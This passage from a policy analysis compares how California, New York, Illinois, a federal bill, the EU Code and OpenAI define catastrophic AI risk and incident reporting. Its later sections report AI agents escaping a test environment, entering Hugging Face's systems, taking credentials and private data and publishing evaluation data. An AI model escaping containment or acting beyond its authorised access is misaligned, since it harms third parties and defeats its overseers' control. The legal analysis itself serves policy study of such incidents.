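| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | more than 50 |
| Damage | at least $1 billion | more than $1 billion |
| All harm from a single incident | not required | required |
| Crimes by a model acting alone | any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | murder, assault, extortion and theft, plus cyberattacks |
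| Theft of a model's weights | reportable if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | prohibited | not prohibited |

The amended law lowers the casualty threshold, but most of its other changes narrow the definition. Suppose a model acting on its own starts fires that destroy $2 billion of property and hurt nobody. This would have been a critical harm under the original definition because arson is a crime of intent. Under the amended definition, it would count only if the model had also evaded someone's control or started the fires through a cyberattack.

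The two terms also differ in how they cover likelihood. Critical harm was an event, and the law had a separate test for whether the risk of that event was unreasonable. The amended definition includes likelihood, as California's does, but the law has no test for whether the risk is too high to accept.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to sign or veto the original bill. New York governors can also sign a bill after the legislature promises to change it later, through what are called "chapter amendments". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's text replaced all of it. She then agreed on a compromise with Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly. Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026.

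Bores gave up the ban on releasing dangerous models. New York also cut both maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also stopped covering distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one.

New York's law keeps some of its sponsor's original bill. A company must report a critical safety incident to New York within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, a power that California's agency lacks. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

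The negotiators probably cared less about the change of term than about the loss of the ban. In public, the law's supporters did not distinguish between the two terms. A New York State Senate press release for the RAISE Act warned that AI in the wrong hands poses "catastrophic risks".

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The Illinois definition has the same numerical thresholds, the same three kinds of conduct and the same three exclusions.

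Illinois added a yearly audit by an independent third party. From 2028, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, including its own safety framework. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

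This audit fills one of the gaps in SB 53, which relies mostly on whistleblowers to reveal that a company has broken its promises. The audit doesn't test whether the promises are good enough. If a company's framework allows it to release a model that could help kill thousands of people, the auditor can only report whether the company followed the framework.

Bores also wanted an audit. When he introduced his bill, he listed four things AI companies should do: have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who raise concerns, and disclose major incidents. Accounts differ on when New York dropped the audit requirement. Cooley writes that the amended law dropped it, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) likewise says that New York had initially passed one. MultiState says an earlier amendment had already removed it, and the June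 2025 text supports this account because it contains no audit requirement.

The audit requirement stayed in the Illinois bill despite heavy lobbying by the technology industry, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join that lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

### Congress edits the definition

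Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, seventeen days after Pritzker signed SB 315. The act grew out of a broader set of proposals called the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

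The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion but changes the part about weapons. The state laws cover a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The federal bill adds cyber weapons and requires the model's help to be "not publicly available" instead of expert-level.

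The addition would cover a model that helps a hacker write software to shut down a power grid, if the attack could do enough damage. The state definitions usually miss this case. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so companies and regulators could disagree about whether an ordinary program for finding security flaws is one.

Companies may also find "not publicly available" easier to get around than the sponsors intended. The bill copies California's exclusion for public information, which doesn't let a company cite a rival's model as the public source. But if every rival's chatbot gives the same advice about a toxin, a company could argue that the advice is publicly available, so its own model's help never met the definition and it doesn't need the exclusion.

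The sponsors also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. In all three states, a company must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act would give a company 72 hours to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights or any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

One of the sponsors, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". An escape can happen without injuring anyone, so a state might never receive a report of it. The original RAISE Act had also required reports even when no one was injured, but New York gave up that requirement four months before the federal sponsors restored it.

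### When benefits outweigh a catastrophe

Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act states how much catastrophic risk is too much. Under its definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

The bill requires less safety from a more useful model. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to an attack that would kill 20,000 people, or 20 expected deaths a year. If its medical uses will probably save 100 lives a year, its benefits outweigh the risk and its safeguards are acceptable. If a second model poses the same risk but will probably save only 10 lives a year, its safeguards are inadequate.

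Economists often judge dams or medicines this way, but they usually have records of past failures to work from, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. The result can also depend on a very small probability. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, which would outweigh the benefits in both examples. If the calculation also includes future generations, as Bostrom's does, hardly any benefit would be large enough. If it puts the chance of extinction at zero, both models look far safer.

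The bill doesn't specify which benefits count. Lives saved presumably do, but the company's profits or an American lead over China might too. The people who benefit from a model may also be different from those who would die in an attack.

"Independent verification organizations" would make this judgment. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them, and each would propose its own methods and measures when it applied. Only "very large" developers would have to hire one. These are companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Smaller companies that had spent at least $1 billion would need only a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois.

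The verifier would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then have a week to judge whether that was enough. A company that refused to hire a verifier, denied it access or failed to respond could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

The bill contains no such penalty for failing the test itself. A company could apparently receive a report that its safeguards were inadequate, answer on time, and leave the safeguards unchanged. The bill tells the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might close this gap. The company must also publish a redacted copy of the report, which would put public pressure on it.

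Verifiers would have a strong reason to be strict, because they would lose their license if models they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had pointed out the problem and the company had ignored them. But the bill protects them from lawsuits over losses that result "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", except for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by willful misconduct. Read literally, this could protect a verifier better after an attack that killed 60 people than after one that killed 40, since the smaller attack might not count as a catastrophic risk that had materialized.

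### A power to suspend a model

The bill's most severe measure applies when the Secretary of Commerce finds that a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, its release or the company's own use of it. This power covers every developer of a frontier model, including those too small to need an audit. If a verifier concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose such a risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

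The bill defines the trigger loosely, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". In ordinary English, an imminent danger is about to cause harm. But a catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm, so a "present" one could be any such possibility that exists today. On that reading, a company that honestly reported that its model posed a catastrophic risk would have given the Secretary sufficient grounds for an order. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but the bill doesn't specify how soon or how likely the disaster must be.

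The procedure makes up for some of this vagueness:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. The provisional order lasts 45 days at most.
3. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
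4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model, such as a fine-tuned copy with a new name, and to later models that a developer trains largely on the original model's outputs. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully break an order face up to ten years in prison.

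The same clause would bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. If Commerce followed the wrong procedure, the company could ask the court to block the action. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model that seemed likely to help kill 30 people would not justify an emergency order. The European Commission can also restrict a model, but its power doesn't depend on a minimum number of deaths.

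The power is only a proposal. When the bill was introduced, the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. It had not advanced further by 9 September 2026, the date of the record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

Three weeks later, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These resemble measures in Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so no term it uses for harm can trigger a penalty or a suspension. Its title refers to how capable AI may become, whereas the state laws and the House bill start from how much harm AI could do.

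### Why so many legislators copied California

A common definition saves companies work, because a developer that has assessed its model's catastrophic risks for California can submit much the same assessment in New York and Illinois. If New York had kept "critical harm", lawyers would have had to check each dangerous scenario against two lists of crimes and two casualty thresholds.

Law firms disagree about how much uniformity this has produced. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws have effectively created a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states anyway. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork." Both descriptions are fair, because the laws share a definition but differ in their deadlines, penalties, regulators and audit requirements.

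Legislators can avoid a fight by copying California's definition. It had already become law despite industry lobbying, signed by a governor who had vetoed its predecessor. By 2026 large companies were complying with it, so opponents in other states could hardly argue that it was unworkable. Sharing a definition also makes it easier for a state to accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own reporting rules. New York and Illinois both allow this if the federal rules are at least as strict.

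Copying California's definition also spread its weaknesses. California's legislators never explained why they chose a threshold of 50 people, and neither the two later state laws nor the federal bill gives a reason for the number. All three also repeat California's redundant exclusion for harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Their use of the same threshold is evidence mainly that California's definition was available to copy, not that there is a consensus on the number.

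### What federal preemption would freeze

The FRONTIER Act would also limit states' power to regulate AI developers, which lawyers call preemption. No state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning public disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reports. It is unclear whether the word "new" protects existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so the sponsors evidently expect it to displace at least parts of them.

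Trahan argues that developers need "a single, clear national standard". The same model serves users in every state, so fifty different sets of safety rules would make little sense. The bill is stricter than any of the three state laws in several respects. State attorneys general who opt in could receive reports and sue companies that break its disclosure and verification rules. Pritzker himself said that Congress "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

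The case against preemption is that it would make the definition much harder to correct. The Under Secretary could not change the threshold of 50 people or add a new kind of dangerous conduct. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the amount of computing power that makes a model a frontier model, but not lower it. Developers keep getting the same performance from less computing, so performance that took 10^26 operations in 2026 may take far fewer a few years later. If a dangerous model fell below the computing threshold, only Congress could bring it under the Act.

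States would also lose their role in trying out rules. Illinois passed the audit requirement that New York had dropped, and the FRONTIER Act then adopted it in much the same language, including the ban on paying auditors according to their findings. If Congress had passed a law with this kind of preemption in 2025, Illinois could not have required the audit. Congress could still hear ideas from researchers and other countries, but none of those would have been tested on American companies first.

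Preemption might give developers a reason to want a broader definition of catastrophic risk. They would normally prefer a narrow one because it brings fewer duties. But the bill stops states from regulating disclosure and audits only for catastrophic risks, so a broader definition would also limit the states more. As written, it would still let states require audits for discrimination, and it expressly lets them protect children from harmful chatbots.

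The clause's part on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring that the harm be catastrophic, so a state might be unable to make a developer report an accident that injured five people. But the clause does not mention bans on release, so a state could argue that it may still prohibit models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, as New York's legislature tried to do in 2025. Developers would answer that such a ban conflicts with the federal system of verification and emergency orders, and a court would have to decide.

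## The same events tested against each definition

California's SB 53, OpenAI's voluntary framework and several researchers attach a number of people to their terms. The table gives each number as a multiple of SB 53's minimum of 51 people. Where a source is vague, the table uses a low reading, taking "thousands" as 2,000, "tens of thousands" as 20,000 and "several million" as 3 million.

| Source | Term | People | Multiple of 51 | Money |
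|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, FRONTIER Act | catastrophic risk | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | 1 | more than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, original | critical harm | 100 dead or seriously injured | 2 | $1 billion |
| OpenAI, voluntary | severe harm | thousands dead or gravely injured | 39 | hundreds of billions |
| Shevlane and colleagues | extreme risk | tens of thousands dead | 392 | hundreds of billions |
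| Chin | catastrophic risk | several million dead | 59,000 | none |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, upper example | global catastrophic risk | 10 million dead | 196,000 | $10 trillion |
| Grey and Segerie | catastrophic risk | 800 million affected | 16 million | none |
| Extinction | extinction risk | about 8 billion dead | 157 million | none |

The EU AI Act and Anthropic's policy are missing because neither sets a number.

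California's legislature and Chin both write "catastrophic risk", but Chin's example is about 59,000 times as large. Someone who hears that a company has assessed its catastrophic risks could picture a bad train crash or several million deaths.

The financial thresholds don't rise in proportion to the casualty thresholds. OpenAI's casualty threshold is about 39 times California's, while its financial threshold is at least 200 times as high. SB 53's thresholds are $1 billion and 51 casualties, or about $20 million per person. The ratio is $100 million per person for OpenAI and $1 million for the 2008 book. The drafters probably didn't intend these ratios as the value of a life. But relative to its casualty threshold, OpenAI's framework requires much more damage than California's law before it counts an attack that destroys property and hurts nobody.

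### Risks and incidents

SB 53 requires a company to assess catastrophic risks before anyone is hurt and to report critical safety incidents after they happen. An event can fall below the threshold for harm and still show that the risk existed. If a model helps someone carry out a gas attack that kills 30 people on a windy day, it might have helped kill 100 on a calm one.

The next table applies five texts to five events. The first answer in each cell shows whether the harm fits the text's definition, and the second shows whether the developer would have to report it to the authorities. OpenAI's framework governs safeguards, so its column has only the first answer. The extinction row assumes a sudden extinction, such as one caused by an engineered pandemic.

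| Event | SB 53 | RAISE Act, original | FRONTIER Act | EU Act and Code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack, 40 dead and 15 injured | yes; yes | no; probably | yes; yes | yes; yes | no |
| Six cyberattacks, $200 million each | no; no | probably; probably | no; no | yes; yes | no |
| Slow damage to elections | no; no | no; no | no; no | probably; unclear | no |
| Human extinction | yes; too late | yes; too late | yes; too late | yes; too late | yes |
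| Hugging Face intrusion | no; disputed | no; probably | no; probably | yes; disputed | no |

New York has replaced the original RAISE Act, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so those two columns show what the texts would have required.

### A chemical attack with 55 casualties

Suppose a model helps a small group make a nerve agent, and the attack kills 40 people and seriously injures 15.

The attack qualifies under the definition in AGORA's copy of SB 53. The definition adds deaths and serious injuries together, for a total of 55, and the attack is a single incident in which the model helped with a chemical weapon. The developer would have 15 days after discovering the attack to report it.

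The attack meets the threshold only narrowly, though. If a court found that five of the injuries were not serious, the total would be exactly 50, and the Act requires more than 50. The developer might then have nothing to report, since nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it, and the model did not deceive its developer. California could answer that the Act covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and that the risk was of a larger attack even if this one fell short of the threshold. The Act doesn't settle whether that argument would succeed. Lawyers would also argue over whether the model's help was "expert-level" and whether the same information was already public.

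The FRONTIER Act gives the same result, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Under this bill, the dispute would be over whether the model's help was "not publicly available".

Under the original RAISE Act, 55 casualties fall well short of critical harm. But AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) shows that developers also had to report lesser "safety incidents", including unauthorized use of a model, if the incident provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A poisoning on this scale would be strong evidence of that risk. The developer could argue that a paying customer's use was authorized, but that might depend on its terms of service.

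Even with 100 casualties, the developer would have had another defense in New York. The original Act attributed an attacker's harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attacker's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. SB 53 requires only that the model "materially contribute" to the harm.

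In Europe, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes chemical attacks under one of its four mandatory risks. It also requires a signatory to report even a single death within ten days of learning that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report.

Fifty-five casualties fall far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework, but the attack could still show that the model had High capability and needed stronger safeguards.

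### Six cyberattacks

Suppose criminals set a model loose and, acting without supervision, it attacks six unrelated companies over a year. Each attack does $200 million in property damage, and nobody is hurt.

The total is $1.2 billion, but under SB 53's single-incident rule each attack reaches only a fifth of the threshold. If no one is injured, the developer probably has nothing to report either. The state could argue that the attacks were one campaign, especially if the model used the same flaw each time.

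The FRONTIER Act has the same rule, and its coverage of cyber weapons doesn't change the sum.

The original RAISE Act had no such rule. It covered at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" caused or materially enabled by a developer's use, storage or release of a model. The six attacks would probably have qualified, since the model acted alone and hacking on this scale is a crime that requires intent. The developer's best defense would have been the clause on intervening humans, because criminals started the attacks. The Act also set no time limit on when the damage had to occur, so thousands of small frauds committed with a popular model might eventually add up to $1 billion. A developer could fairly object that such a total is not a catastrophe.

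The European Code covers the attacks as cyber offence if they are large-scale and sophisticated. It gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the signatory may put them in one report. An attack split into six parts might therefore involve less paperwork, but the signatory would still have to report it.

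OpenAI's definition doesn't require a single incident, so the company could add together the damage from separate attacks. It would take about 1,000 attacks of this size to reach $200 billion.

### Slow damage to elections

Suppose voters in several countries come to rely on chatbots that slightly slant political information. Over ten years, trust in elections falls and losing parties stop accepting the results. Nobody dies and no property is lost.

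This case meets none of the conditions in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act because it involves no casualties, property damage, listed conduct or single incident. Under the original RAISE Act, a model that forged ballots on its own might have committed a crime requiring intent, but critical harm still required casualties or financial damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework. The academic definition that Chin uses could cover the damage even without deaths, because severe disruption of the global political order is enough.

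The European Code comes closest of the five texts. It requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which means the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through the targeting of large populations or important decision-makers. A company whose chatbot slanted its answers by accident could say the distortion wasn't strategic. The company would still have to consider the danger, since Samwald and colleagues also list risks to democratic processes. But it could argue that weaker models slant information too, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones.

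Reporting would be harder still. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, a serious incident can be a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Code requires the report to give the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximation, along with the victims and the chain of events. If the incident were a ten-year decline, a company would struggle to say when it began.

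### Human extinction

Extinction exceeds every number in the first table, but whether SB 53 covers it depends on how it happens. An engineered virus or a model that escaped control would qualify if it killed everyone. If people instead handed their farms, factories and armies to AI systems over several generations and slowly died out, it would be hard to identify a single incident, so a company could argue that this path to extinction was not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

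None of the five texts adds a special duty for extinction. The original RAISE Act covered it with the same ban on release as the risk of 100 casualties. Samwald and colleagues call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk and count irreversibility among the relevant factors. A European company should therefore examine extinction more closely than other systemic risks, but follow the same procedure.

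Deadlines for incident reports offer no protection against extinction, since nobody would be left to write the report. Any protection has to come from assessing the risk beforehand, which depends heavily on the word "material", a term SB 53 does not define. If it refers to expected harm, even a one-in-157-million chance of extinction might qualify, since that amounts to 51 expected deaths. If it means that the event must be reasonably likely, a one-in-a-million chance might not qualify.

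### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The texts differ most over a loss of control that injures nobody, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped their isolation and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models compromised parts of both companies' systems, obtained limited private data and gained credentials to Hugging Face's messaging platform. The models also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

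None of these consequences is a death or injury, and limited private data is unlikely to be worth $1 billion. LawAI, which studies law and AI, said it was "far from clear" whether the breach triggered mandatory disclosure under the state laws.

Only the clause on models that deceive their developer could apply without any harm. OpenAI could say that its agents exceeded their limits without deceiving anyone. It could also cite the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this argument is weaker because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking. The clause also requires that catastrophic risk had materially increased. To show this, the state could quote OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

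If the intrusion was reportable in California, the deadline was 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI connected it to its own agents. OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July, but a public statement is not a report to the Office of Emergency Services. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, wrote that SB 53 had not covered the intrusion, and that Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, considered this a mistake. Pho's reading of the law is probably the better one, but the clause on deception leaves some doubt.

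California's law can also cover such an event through the developer's published framework, which must address models that get around oversight during internal use. In that case, the framework's wording matters more than the threshold of 50. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it and said its framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

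The original RAISE Act would have been clearer. Its definition of a safety incident included a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", again if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that a limited loss of data is weak evidence about the risk of 100 casualties. If that argument failed, the company would have had to report the incident by 23 July.

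The bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives covers any loss of control, with or without an injury, and would also have required a report by 23 July. It doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could argue that it never lost control because it was always able to stop the agents and eventually did. But a company can hardly control activity it doesn't know about, and the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems more than a week before OpenAI linked the intrusion to them.

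Under the European Code, a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported even if no one is injured, so the deadline would have been 25 July. A company could object that the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches and that, under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's. The Commission would then have to show serious harm to property or another effect listed in the Act, such as a breach of rights that protect personal data.

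The other objection is that the main model was for internal research only, so the Act's research exclusion might apply. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu also exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others, provided that they don't affect people's rights. It is hard to call this evaluation purely internal, because it ended inside another company's servers. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and the research exclusion would not cover a model already on the European market.

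OpenAI's framework would not classify the consequences as severe harm, but the company still called for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That description closely matches the Hugging Face intrusion and has no threshold for deaths or financial losses.

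### Decisive and accumulative risk

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act treat a catastrophe as one event, and so do some philosophers. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, who sees a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad in total. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view of existential risk and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust over time until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilization can't recover.

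Suppose a decade of AI-run cyberattacks leaves banks fragile, and manipulated elections leave few people trusting their governments. An ordinary recession then brings down both, and millions die. The recession involves no model, and each earlier attack was too small to count under SB 53. AI could be a main cause of an existential catastrophe without any company having a catastrophic risk to report. The European definition covers this case better because Samwald and colleagues tell companies to consider whether a risk can set off chain reactions or other systemic risks.

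Kasirzadeh argues that such a path is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. There is also a good case for leaving gradual harms out of laws like SB 53. They are hard to test for, and a regulator may have no obvious company to fine. Chin notes that when harm comes from interactions between several parties, it may be impossible to trace it to one of them.

Someone would also have to decide how much damage is too much. Kasirzadeh says that setting a critical threshold for social risks would take historical evidence, expert consensus and continual monitoring, and leaves that work to others. Without that threshold, a company could not know when it had broken the law. Election and privacy laws can address parts of the problem without defining it as a catastrophe, and SB 53's findings favor "targeted interventions".

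This argument is convincing for the slow damage to elections, but much less so for the six cyberattacks, which have dates, victims and known costs, and all involve the same model. A legislature could add up the damage a model does within, say, twelve months. The time limit would also avoid the original RAISE Act's problem of counting small frauds indefinitely.

Europe's Code offers a more modest remedy by requiring signatories that report a serious incident to include related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Regulators can then see harm building up before anyone has to decide whether it is a catastrophe.
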